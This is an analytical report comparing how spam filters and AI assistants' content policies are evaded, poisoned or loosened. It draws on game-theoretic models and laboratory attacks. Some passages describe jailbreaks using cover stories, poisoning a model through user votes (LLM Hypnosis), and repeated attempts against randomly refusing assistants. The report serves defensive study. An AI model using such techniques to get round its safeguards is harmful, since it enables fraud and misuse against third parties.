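# How Strategic Users Wear Down AI Assistants' Content Policies: Evidence from Spam Filtering

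## Content policies, spam filters and the ways they can fail

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI model that a company offers to the public as a chatbot or as an agent, a program that carries out tasks for the user. The company writes a content policy that sets out what the assistant will produce and what it will refuse. Some users try to get round these rules, and others press the company to change them. Email services have faced both pressures for more than twenty years. Their spam filters enforce a content policy on which messages reach the inbox, and the senders who object to it include fraudsters, ordinary shops and American political parties that raise money by email. The record on spam is far longer than the record on assistants, but its usefulness as a guide to them depends partly on how the two systems work and who plays which part in each.

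### How a spam filter decides

Most filters give each message a score and compare it with a threshold. SpamAssassin, a free filter for mail servers, adds up points. In one set of its scores, a "Dear friend" greeting is worth 2.577 points and a "100% guaranteed" claim 2.699. Neither alone reaches the default threshold of 5.0, but together they total 5.276, so the message counts as spam. The developers set most of these values by running the filter's tests over collections of mail and letting a simple learning algorithm find the weights, aiming for roughly one wrongly blocked message in every 2,500 good ones. Even so, SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* calls 5.0 "quite aggressive", suitable for one person's mail but not for an internet provider with many customers.

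Other filters learn their scores word by word. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out the arithmetic of one of them, SpamBayes, which starts from mail already sorted into spam and "ham", the trade's name for good mail. Each word $w$ gets a raw score

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the share of the spam in the training mail that contains the word, and $h_w$ is the share of the ham that does. Suppose there are 1,000 messages of each sort, and "refinance" occurs in 90 of the spam and 10 of the ham. The word then scores 0.9. The program pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, so that one odd message does not count for much, and combines the most telling words into a message score between 0 and 1. With the default settings a score up to 0.15 means ham, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything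 between is "unsure".

Large mail services combine several such methods. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described Gmail's system in 2007 as a mixture of fixed rules, learned rules, clustering and sender reputation, which is a running record of how much spam and good mail each source has sent. Mail from a source with a very low reputation goes straight to spam. Much of the data for both the reputations and the learned rules comes from recipients who press "Report Spam" or "Not Spam".

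Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the filter will make two kinds of error. A false positive is a good message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is spam that gets through. Lowering one usually raises the other, and they do not cost the same. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, points out that a false negative causes slight irritation while a false positive can lose an important message without trace. The sensible threshold follows from the ratio of the costs. If $p$ is the probability that a message is spam, blocking it is worthwhile when

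$$p \cdot \text{cost}(FN) > (1-p) \cdot \text{cost}(FP)$$

Under Fawcett's working assumption that a lost message is ten times as bad as a piece of spam that gets through, the filter should block a message only if the probability that it is spam is above about 0.91. An early research filter that Fawcett cites used a threshold of 0.999, which implies that a lost message is 999 times as bad. Researchers mostly guessed at these figures, and only the recipient knows how much a lost message would have mattered.

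### How an assistant's policy becomes behaviour

An assistant has no equivalent of a spam filter's single score and threshold. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes the layers in its own assistant. The first is a written usage policy, which outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety test with difficult requests. Staff then decide which behaviours training should encourage, and they can adjust the reward models, which grade the assistant's answers during training. The result is a tendency to refuse certain things, which nobody can read off a list of points.

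Separate models called safeguard classifiers also help enforce the policy. They run alongside the conversation and check inputs or outputs, each for a particular kind of violation. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions to the assistant's prompt to steer the answer (Anthropic's example is a user who seems to be generating spam), and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether. Repeated violations can lead to a warning or the loss of the account. Staff also study summaries of many interactions, because some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone.

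Safeguard classifiers are the closest equivalent to spam filters, since both judge whether an item is allowed. Trained refusal has no close counterpart in email, because a mail service judges messages that other people wrote, while an assistant either writes the forbidden text itself or refuses to.

### Evasion, poisoning and exemption

Policy erosion is a growing gap between what a policy is for and what the system does, so a filter that has always missed the same share of spam is imperfect but has not eroded. Strategic users (people who change their behaviour because of how a filter or policy works) can widen the gap through evasion, poisoning or exemption.

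Evasion means altering a message or request so that enforcement misses it, without changing the rule. In one of Fawcett's examples, spammers who found that filters were catching the name of a drug began to write "v.ia.g.ra", which people can read easily but a simple word filter does not recognise. The equivalent for an assistant is a jailbreak, a request designed to make the assistant break its own policy. Someone who has failed to get the text of a fraudulent bank email might ask again and say it is for a staff training exercise. Real security trainers make the same request in much the same words. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency's guide (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "evasion" only for attacks on systems that classify or predict, and puts attacks on systems that generate text under other headings, such as direct prompting. This report uses "evasion"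 for both because the tactics are similar.

Poisoning works earlier, on the examples or feedback from which a system learns. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammer groups that reported huge quantities of spam to Gmail as "not spam", hoping to change what the filter treated as spam. Gmail saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but Bursztein gives no figure for any damage. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in a laboratory experiment that one ordinary user of an assistant could change the model for everybody using only prompts and up or down votes. Because a model's answers vary, the attacker can repeat a prompt until the desired false answer appears, then vote for it. Training on those votes makes the model more likely to repeat it. The researchers planted invented facts, insecure coding habits and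 false financial news this way. The attack works only if a developer trains on users' votes without filtering them well, and the experiment doesn't show how many do.

Exemption means pressuring the operator into changing the rule, or who is subject to it, without tampering with the system that enforces it. In *The Spam Definition and Legalization Game* (2003), Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources for mail servers to block, accused spammers of trying to redefine "spam" so that lawmakers would legalise unsolicited bulk mail. According to Spamhaus, their new definition came down to "that which we do not send". Spamhaus was a party to the dispute, so its account of the spammers' motives needs some caution, but the tactic is clear enough. Similarly, a group of security firms might persuade the developer of an AI assistant to let it answer their members' questions about malicious software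 while still refusing everyone else's.

An exemption might well improve a policy. It erodes the policy only if the new rule serves the policy's purpose worse than the old one did, and the two sides will usually disagree about that. This disagreement makes exemption harder to measure than evasion, which leaves the rule unchanged.

### Why blocking too much is also a failure

A filter that blocked everything would stop all spam, but nobody would use it. According to Fawcett, the head of technology at one mail-filtering company argued that losing even a little good mail defeats the filter's purpose, because users must then go through the spam folder themselves.

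Attackers can wear down a filter by making it stricter. Nelson and colleagues sent a test filter spam full of ordinary vocabulary. Once the filter had trained on those messages as spam, it gave ordinary words high spam scores and began to filter out good mail. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter became useless to most people, who would presumably switch it off and let all the spam in. A dishonest contractor could use a narrower version of this attack by sending a client spam that names a rival firm and its products, which trains the client's filter to hide the rival's bid. Bursztein reports the same idea in live systems, where people file false complaints to bring down competitors.

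Overrefusal, an assistant's form of false positive, means refusing a request that its policy allows. Anthropic says that limiting enforcement on harmless content is one of the main difficulties in building its classifiers. On self-harm, it worked with ThroughLine, an organisation that supports people in crisis, so that Claude would not simply refuse to engage with someone in distress. Refusing such a person may itself cause harm, which a count of bad outputs alone would miss. That count would also give a perfect score to an assistant that refused everyone.

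### Who is the adversary, and who can complain

The two systems fail in similar ways, but the people around them stand in different places.

| | Email | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits the item | The sender, usually a stranger to the recipient's mail service | The user, who is often a paying customer |
| Whom the policy protects | Mainly the recipient | Often a third party, sometimes the user |
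| Who sees a false negative | The recipient, in the inbox | The user who asked for it |
| Who sees a false positive | Nobody, unless the recipient opens the spam folder | The user, at once |
| Where labels come from | Largely recipients' clicks | The developer's tests, classifiers and reviewers, plus any user votes it trains on |

In email, the sender is the adversary, and the filter relies mainly on the recipients it protects for labels, which are patchy. Taylor and colleagues complained that many users rarely report anything and hardly ever look in the spam folder. If fewer than half of the recipients report a new campaign, most copies of it could enter the training data as examples of good mail. Google's published measure of false positives, the share of good mail that users report as "Not spam", has the same weakness, since users must find a message in the spam folder before they can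 report it. Still, most people who report messages have an honest interest in a filter that works.

An assistant's customer may also be its adversary, even within one conversation. The victim of a fraudulent email never saw the conversation that produced it and has no button for reporting the misuse to the assistant's developer. The developer therefore has to judge most cases of misuse itself, and it will tend to find the kinds it has thought to look for.

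This could also change the direction of the pressure, because email recipients annoyed by spam ask for a stricter filter, while users annoyed by an assistant's refusals ask for a looser policy. A fraudster who gets what they wanted has no reason to report it. If a developer trained naively on user approval, ordinary use might loosen the policy even without an attacker. The developer could also have a financial reason to loosen it, since refusing a subscriber may lose a sale, whereas turning away a spammer costs a mail service little. In the developer's favor, it sees the request, the answer and the account's history, and it can decline to produce the answer at all.

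Outgoing spam more closely resembles the problem an assistant faces. Spammers open accounts at reputable email services and send from there, so the adversary is one of the service's own customers and the victim is a customer of another service. Taylor and colleagues found outgoing spam harder to stop than incoming spam, partly because the service does not always learn how a message was finally classified.

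### What counts as spam

People have never agreed on what the filter should block, although all of this assumes that they do. Spamhaus defines spam as bulk email sent without the recipient's verifiable permission, regardless of its content. *The working definition of spam*, a set of university course notes, points out that spam can therefore be political or religious as easily as commercial, and that ignoring content makes a rule easier to defend against the charge of suppressing speech.

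Google defines spam as anything the user does not want, according to Taylor and colleagues. Word to the Wise's *Define "spam"* (2010), by a consultant who advises senders on getting mail delivered, lists ten definitions in use, including "mail that other people send". Blocklists such as Spamhaus go by whether the recipient gave permission. Many large providers go by what their users complain about, so they don't have to argue with senders about who signed up for what. Fawcett uses a narrower definition, unsolicited commercial email from a stranger. A political party's appeal for donations may not count as commercial. Cormack, reviewing research on filters, thought the typical user's definition was no more formal than "I know it when I see it".

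These differences affect which emails count as spam. Suppose a voter signed up for a candidate's emails two years ago, now gets three a day and has started reporting them. The emails are spam by the complaint test but not by the permission test, at least until the voter withdraws consent. The campaign can truthfully say that its supporters signed up, and the mail service can truthfully say that its users do not want the messages. If a party instead buys a list of likely supporters and emails them unasked, and most are delighted to get the message, the mailing is spam by the permission test but not by the complaint test.

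*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) compared how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo treated campaign mail in the 2020 US election, without an agreed definition of spam. The academic definitions it reviews depend on whether the mail is unsolicited and whether the recipient has any relation to the sender or interest in the mail. Google's definition was much looser, and Outlook and Yahoo had published none. The researchers subscribed all their test accounts to the campaigns and studied what happened to the mail, regardless of how each service defined spam. Because the accounts had subscribed, a campaign email in the spam folder was a mistake under the academic definitions, but not necessarily under Google's. The researchers raise the possibility that the filters had learned from other voters' spam reports.

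### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models treat filtering as a game between sender and filter, and show what follows if both sides behave as assumed. Laboratory attacks, such as those by Nelson and colleagues and by Hillel and colleagues, show that a failure can happen under stated conditions, but not how often people cause it in practice. Measuring that requires records from working systems. These come mostly from operators, who choose what to publish.

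Outsiders can audit a system by feeding it test cases. An audit can establish an outcome disparity, meaning that the system blocks one group more often than another. Unequal treatment, meaning that the groups are treated differently when everything else relevant is the same, is much harder to prove because outsiders can't see the company's sender reputations and complaint records. Case histories of rule changes show who pressed for what and when the operator gave way, but rarely what the operator would have done without that pressure. Erosion is a change over time, so showing it requires comparable measurements of the same system from at least two dates.

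## Game models and laboratory tests of spam filters

A spammer who knows how a filter works can write messages that get past it, and the filter's operator can then change the filter. Since 2004 computer scientists have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out where this exchange leads. They have also run laboratory tests on stored mail. Their filters are simpler than those of the large mail services, but the tests measure exactly how much spam gets through and how much work this takes the attacker.

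### When the spammer knows the filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. In the paper's tests, the filter gains 1 point for every correct decision and loses 1 for every piece of spam it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the test, for every good message it blocks. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and nothing for one that doesn't.

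The spammer can disguise a message, but a heavily altered advertisement sells less, so every change has a price. The model describes a message $x$ by its features, meaning whatever the filter measures, such as whether a certain word is present. If $W_i(x_i, x'_i)$ is the price of changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x'_i$, the whole disguise costs

$$W(x,x') = \sum_i W_i(x_i, x'_i)$$

In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words and loses 1 point for each. In other versions, the spammer loses 0.1 points per added character, or can replace words with synonyms and loses 1 point per replacement.

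The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence and combines the evidence into the odds that the message is spam. It blocks the message if those odds are above a threshold. The threshold depends on the penalties for the two kinds of error, as in Fawcett's rule, and also on the points for correct decisions. With the 10-point penalty, the threshold is $(1+10)/(1+1) = 5.5$, so the filter blocks a message if the probability of spam is above about 0.85. With the 1,000-point penalty, the probability has to be above 0.998.

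The spammer's best reply is to leave alone any message that already passes. For a blocked message, the spammer looks for the set of changes that brings the odds down to the threshold with the smallest loss of points, and makes them if that loss is less than the 20 points at stake. If adding words is the only option, the spammer starts with the words most typical of good mail and stops as soon as the message would pass.

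The researchers then built an adjusted filter on the assumption that spammers do exactly this. For each incoming message $x'$, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into $x'$:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

where $A(x)$ is the version of $x$ that the spammer would actually send. Suppose a loan advertisement arrives with just enough words about grammar to pass the old filter. Very little ordinary spam looks like that, but a lot of disguised spam would, so the adjusted filter blocks it. The reasoning also works in the other direction. If a message looks like spam and a few extra words would have hidden the fact, a competent spammer would have added them, so the message is more likely to be honest.

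The main test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The results below are for the 10-point penalty.

| Spammer's tactic | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, adjusted filter | Good mail blocked, ordinary filter | Good mail blocked, adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – | 2 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
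| Using synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Once the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed every piece of spam. The adjusted filter recovered almost all of the lost performance, though less when the spammer substituted synonyms. But the test gave it large advantages. It was built with exact information about the changes the spammer could make and the penalty for each, its training mail was clean, and the spammer assumed that the old filter was still in place. The legitimate mail also came from a single specialist list, whose vocabulary is much narrower than an ordinary inbox's.

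Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, and the two never reached a stable state. The spammer filled messages with words that the filter treated as good, and the filter then learned that these words occurred in spam. The spammer stopped using them, so a round later the filter treated them as good again. The filter's performance swung between two levels but did not steadily decline, and in every round the adjusted filter did much better than the ordinary one.

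### When the spammer has to find out

Spammers rarely know what weight a filter gives to each word. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) gave the attacker only a test account behind the filter, to send messages to and see which ones arrived. The attacker starts with one spam message that the filter blocks and one good message that it lets through. The attacker only has to find a message that gets through and is still close to the original spam, not work out the whole filter.

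Lowd and Meek's method starts from a good message and removes its differences from the spam one at a time, keeping each change if the message still passes the filter. It then tries to replace two differences with one, and stops when no such step works. They proved that against a linear filter (one that adds up a fixed weight for each feature), the final disguise needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. The proof assumes that features are either present or absent and that every change counts equally. The number of test messages remains practical because it grows as a power of the number of features, not exponentially.

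They tried this on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median successful attack on a naive Bayes filter took about 25,000 test messages and ended with 34 changes. Against a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but sets them to separate spam from good mail as sharply as possible, the median was about 10,000 test messages and 12 changes. Even the worst disguises needed only 50% more changes than the best possible. These figures leave out the runs that failed at the start, 16% against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. In those runs, changing words in the body never changed the filter's decision, because other features outweighed them.

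In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of good words that a spammer could reuse across many messages instead of searching again for each one. The table shows how many words it takes to get half of the currently blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
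| Educated guess from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

To make the educated guess, a spammer compares how often words appear in public sources, such as news articles, with how often they appear in an archive of spam. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, apparently because so much spam already contained them. Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to defeat by testing because it relied on a few words with very large weights, which testing reveals.

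Whether testing a filter is worthwhile depends on how many inboxes the attacker could reach. Lowd and Meek pointed out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to reach 10 million inboxes, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. They doubted that an operator could defend a filter by making its answers partly random, because the attacker could repeat each test and average the results.

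Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. The researchers then added 5,000 recent messages, including disguised spam, to the training data and gave them extra weight. Both filters then performed about as well as they had before the attacks, or slightly better. But the spammer in this test kept using the same word list after the filter had learned from it, so the result shows that retraining can counter a known attack, but not how long it would keep working against a spammer who tested the filter again. Lowd and Meek said they assumed, "and hope!", that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

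### When the spammer gets into the training data

Frequent retraining also gives attackers more chances to influence what the filter learns. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) classifies attacks by whether they poison the training data or target a filter that is already trained, and by whether they let bad items in or keep good ones out. The best-known experiments on spam filters use poisoning to keep good mail out.

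People who worked on filters knew of this danger early. A SpamAssassin (2004) presentation described spam worded much like conversational English, which would bias the filter against good mail once users trained it on those messages. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reported two tests with common words, in which the share of flagged messages that were actually spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

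Nelson and colleagues measured how little access the attacker needs. They imagined an organisation that retrains the SpamBayes filter every week or so on everyone's mail. The attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and the organisation correctly labels every attack message as spam. In the main test, the training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The attacker added 101 more, each containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of good mail. The Usenet word list worked better than a dictionary because it includes the slang and misspellings people use in email.

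The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. At 204 messages, about 2% of the total, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail. An operator who checked message length would presumably notice, although the researchers thought an attacker could adapt to such checks.

An attack on one particular email needs far fewer words. The researchers targeted 20 good messages and let the attacker guess some of the words in each. With 300 attack messages against a training set of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The sample is small, but the mechanism is simple. The attack raises the spam scores of the guessed words much more than it lowers the scores of the other words.

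Their main defence tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The operator trains a small filter with and without the message, compares how many errors each version makes on 50 other messages, and repeats this with five different samples. The operator then leaves out any message that does too much damage. Every dictionary-style attack message reduced the number of good messages delivered correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4 on average. A cutoff between these values caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. The defence could not identify attacks aimed at a particular email, because they harm a message that hasn't arrived yet.

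A second defence reset the filter's thresholds after each round of training. Good mail no longer went to the spam folder, but almost all the spam was marked "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training mail. The user would have to sort it by hand. On the SpamBayes mailing list, one reader suggested adding the message-testing defence to the program. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that choosing training messages by hand already had much the same effect. That may be true for one careful person, but a service with millions of users can't choose its training messages by hand.

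### What a stricter filter costs honest people

An operator can also respond by blocking more messages. Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above 3.2. A spam message scores 6.5, and each harmless word the spammer adds lowers its score by 0.5. Seven words bring the score down to 3.0, and the message gets through. If the operator then lowers the threshold to 1.2, the spammer needs four more words, eleven in total, to get through with a score of 1.0.

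Whether four more words deter the spammer depends on what the message is worth. Suppose each added word takes 1 point off the spammer's payoff. If the message earns 20 points, as in the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer still profits after adding all eleven words. If it earns 9, adding seven words was worthwhile but adding eleven is not, so the stricter threshold stops the spam. In both cases, if 2% of 10,000 honest messages score between 1.2 and 3.2, the filter now blocks 200 that it used to deliver. Against the 20-point spammer, the operator loses those 200 messages without stopping the spam.

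Honest senders could also add harmless words. An honest message that scores 2.9 would pass with four of them. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a measure of such adjustments called social burden, the total of the least effort that each qualified person must make to be accepted. In the example, each of the 200 senders needs to add one to four words, so the new threshold adds 200 to 800 words of social burden.

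In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018) examined institutions that set stricter boundaries because they expect people to game them. They proved that in their model any gain to the institution also increases social burden, and showed that this burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. A large retailer can pay a specialist to rewrite its newsletter until the filter accepts it, while a small charity may never find out that its appeals are going to spam. Similarly, a nurse who asks an assistant about dangerous doses can explain why, but explaining takes more effort for someone writing in a second language.

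Subsidies don't always help the people with the highest costs. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* cites a proof that subsidising a disadvantaged group's costs can sometimes leave that group worse off. This might happen, for example, if the institution responds to the subsidy by demanding more effort.

The adjusted filter of Dalvi and colleagues seems to be an exception, since it caught the disguised spam and also blocked fewer good messages. It used detailed knowledge of how spammers disguise their mail to pick out the messages that fitted, instead of lowering the threshold for everyone. An operator without that knowledge has to rely more on thresholds, which puts a greater burden on honest people. The model also assumes that honest senders never change what they write, so it leaves out any effort on their part.

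### Where repeated play might settle

In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer responds to the latest filter without considering the next one. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, assumed a spammer who thinks further ahead. They modeled this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. The spammer changes the spam, and the operator then retrains the filter as well as possible against it. The spammer anticipates this and picks the change that will earn the most after the filter has been retrained. The result is an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

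In one simulation, the filter measures a single quantity that separates good items from bad ones with an error rate of 0.2%. If disguise takes no effort, the error rate at equilibrium rises to around 20%, even with the best possible filter against that disguise. Slightly increasing the effort required changes very little. Past a certain level of effort, the error rate drops sharply, and at a high enough level it returns almost to 0.2%.

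Another of their simulations shows how an operator can end up giving up on a warning sign altogether. The sign, which might be a suspicious phrase, appears in 80% of spam and 10% of good mail, and spam makes up 80% of all mail. At first, a message with the sign is spam with a probability of 0.97, so blocking it makes sense. The operator regards a lost good message as six times as bad as a missed piece of spam, and should therefore block only if the probability is above 6/7, or about 0.857. The spammer removes the sign from 13 out of every 16 spam messages that would have carried it, which leaves it in 15% of spam. The probability that a message with the sign is spam is now

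$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.15}{0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.10} = 0.857$$

which is exactly the point at which blocking stops being worthwhile. The filter lets everything through, including the spam that still carries the sign. The operator has followed the same sensible rule throughout, but the filter now blocks nothing.

If a lost message is only three times as bad, the spammer can remove the sign from only about 59% of the messages that carried it. Removing it more often would make blocking all mail the filter's best response. The share of spam that gets through still rises from 20% to 67.5%. In these simulations, an attacker can get more spam through when the operator worries more about blocking good mail.

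Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, modelled a defender and an attacker who choose at the same time. The defender doesn't know whether a given user is an attacker or an honest person whose behaviour varies at random. An attack $v$ brings a reward $R(v)$, and being caught costs the attacker $c_d$. A false alarm costs the defender $c_{fa}$. If the defender always used the same threshold, the attacker would stay just below it, so the defender has to vary the threshold unpredictably. The attacker's best plan is to imitate honest users, but only in the kinds of behaviour that bring the highest rewards. If a fraction $p$ of users are attackers and honest people choose behaviour $v$ with probability $P_N(v)$, then wherever the attacker faces some risk of being caught but no certainty, the attacker chooses $v$ with probability

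$$\alpha_v = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\cdot P_N(v)$$

In their numerical example, a fifth of users are attackers, a false alarm lowers the defender's payoff by 140, and detection lowers the attacker's by 120. About 54% of users who show any such behaviour are then attackers. At that proportion, the expected gain from flagging one more user equals the expected loss from a false alarm, so the defender has no reason to be stricter or more lenient.

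Lowd and Meek thought random answers would be of little use because an attacker can test again. Randomness works better here because the attacker loses something valuable with each detection, such as an account that took months to build up. A spammer who loses nothing when the filter blocks a test message can keep trying.

Dritsoula and colleagues also simulated a defender who adds a second kind of evidence. The defender gained a lot while the attacker didn't know about it, but most of the gain disappeared once the attacker found out and adapted. A new detection method may therefore look better in its first few months than it will later.

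They acknowledge that their model doesn't fit ordinary spam filtering, because the model's attacker keeps the reward even when caught, while a spammer earns nothing from a message nobody sees. Fake news and malicious phone apps fit better, since they can make money before anyone removes them. An assistant may or may not fit the model. If it refuses a request, the user gets nothing, as with blocked spam. If the company closes an account after the assistant has given a harmful answer, the user keeps the answer and loses only future access.

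### What the models predict about erosion

A policy does not erode without limit in any of these models. In one, the results swing between two levels, and in the others they reach an equilibrium. A filter may become much less effective before reaching that point, but further decline would require an outside change, such as an easier way to disguise spam. Lowd and Meek anticipated such a change in 2005, when they suggested that spammers could use a language model to turn a list of good words into natural sentences.

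The attacker's costs matter most. A small increase in the cost of disguising spam may have no effect, while a somewhat larger one stops the attack. An operator who tries a small increase and sees no benefit could wrongly conclude that raising costs doesn't work.

Query access, meaning the chance to test a system and see how it responds, also makes erosion more likely. A spammer has to set up test accounts, but an assistant's user sees the result of every attempt immediately. Someone who wants one forbidden answer can't spread the work of 25,000 tests over millions of messages, unless other people can reuse the successful request, but that person needs to succeed only once. If an assistant randomly complied with 1% of independent attempts, 100 tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Randomness in an assistant's refusals could therefore help the attacker.

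Fast retraining helps as long as something in the messages still separates good from bad. In the equilibrium of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, the operator retrains perfectly after every move, but the filter still gets worse because the disguised items look more like the honest ones. The researchers say the operator must then measure something new or make disguise harder. Their example is a lender that checks whether applicants really own their homes.

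Unlike the spammers in these models, real spammers are numerous and don't know each other's costs or the filter's. They can also do more than add words or choose synonyms. For example, a misspelling such as "v.ia.g.ra" changes how the filter breaks up the text. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that learning filters were caught in the same cat-and-mouse game they were supposed to end, and proposed letting the filter also learn how to divide up a message. These differences make real filters easier to evade than the models suggest. But large mail services also use sender reputation, which adding a few good words to the body doesn't improve, so the laboratory attacks probably overstate how easily a spammer could defeat a whole service.

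The numbers transfer even less well to assistants. Lowd and Meek's proofs apply to filters that add up fixed weights. Assistants don't decide refusals that way, so the counts of test messages are little help in estimating how many attempts a jailbreak takes. Disguising spam with extra words also makes the advertisement less persuasive, whereas a user may be able to disguise a request with a one-sentence cover story and get an answer that is just as useful.

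The hardest problem for an assistant is that an honest request and a malicious one can be identical, as with the fake bank email for staff training. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues include a case like this, in which disguised bad items are indistinguishable from good ones. The filter must then pass everything or block everything, depending on which error is worse, and retraining can't help. A developer could still ask for proof of identity or check the account's other activity.

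All of these models also keep the rule fixed. The spammer in the threshold example can add eleven words or give up, but can't press the operator to restore the threshold to 3.2 or exempt certain senders. The models therefore cover evasion and poisoning but not exemption.

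## What happened to deployed spam filters, 2002 to 2026

Spam filters in everyday use did not steadily get worse. Any fixed set of rules caught less as spam changed, but maintainers kept writing new rules, and the large mail services came to rely more on the sender's record and less on the message's text. The evidence that old rules lost their value is good up to about 2010. Later evidence comes mainly from the requirements and statistics that mail services publish for senders, which show little about how much spam still gets through.

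### Filters that read the text

The first filters matched fixed phrases, which worked while spammers were few and repeated themselves. Josephsen (2006), in *Homeless Vikings*, puts the end of this period at around 2000, when misspelled and broken-up words became common. Fawcett collected examples in which spammers had put invisible HTML comments in the middle of words, so that a phrase displayed as "click here" reached the filter as a few letters at a time with gibberish between them. Some filters then began to strip out the hidden code before checking the message, and to count it as further evidence of spam.

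Another defence, from late 2000, reduced each message to a fuzzy checksum, a short code that stays much the same when the message changes slightly. The filter compared this code with a shared database of codes from known spam. To evade the filter, spammers added random gibberish so that copies of the same message differed more, and they poisoned the database by reporting legitimate messages as spam.

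In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham published an essay, "A Plan for Spam", that made learning filters such as SpamBayes popular. By the end of 2006 there were at least a dozen such programs. Fawcett had already described spammers padding their messages with common English words to fool these filters, and Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005 that padding could work, so Josephsen's claim that spammers had found no way to beat the filters in four years was too generous. But many people trained their filters on their own mail, so a list of words that fooled one filter might not have fooled the next.

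Spammers could also put the whole advertisement in a picture, where a filter that checks only text would miss it. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) examined 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 and found that the share with an image attachment never reached 5%. They suggest this was partly because services such as Gmail hid pictures until the user chose to see them. Links were far more common, and many led to legitimate sites such as Facebook or Google, so a filter that judges a message by its links has to check them all to find the bad one.

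### Why live mail is hard to measure

The share of spam in incoming mail changes all the time, which makes it hard to tell whether a filter is getting worse. Fawcett reports that one man who tested filters on his own mail for a month found that spam made up from 32% to 90% of a day's messages. If his filter missed 5% of spam and never blocked good mail, about 2% of the messages in his inbox would be spam on the day with the lowest share, and 31% on the day with the highest. He might well think the filter had broken down, although it was working as before.

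The subjects of spam change too. Fawcett counted words week by week in an archive of spam from 2002. Words such as "free" and "click" recurred throughout the year, but "Nigeria", "Lagos" and "beneficiary" surged together in a single week, when a fraud about a Nigerian bank account was circulating. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards with pictures of Iraq's most wanted men. It soon died down, and most of the words peculiar to it stopped being useful for detecting spam.

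A filter can therefore lose accuracy even if nobody is trying to evade it. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of drift over a longer period. The most common topic in their collection was business news before 2004 and account information by 2013, often in messages that imitated notices from social networks.

### How quickly old rules lost their value

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on the same 2.2 million messages, which spamtraps had received between 1998 and 2010. Spamtraps are addresses never used to sign up for anything, so mail that arrives there is almost certainly spam. The researchers switched off blocklists and other outside information because they could not recreate what these had contained in earlier years, so the test covers only what the filter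 could find in the message itself.

For five of the six releases, the number of new rules that an average message triggered fell after the release came out. The exception was the 2009 release, which had been available for only eight months. The change could be quick. Over 65% of the spam from 2006 matched more rules from the January 2007 release than from any other, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007 did.

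Guerra and colleagues think that spammers noticed when a filter could detect their tricks and stopped using them. This is probably only part of the explanation. The developers wrote each release after studying the spam they already had, so the release was bound to fit that spam better than spam sent later.

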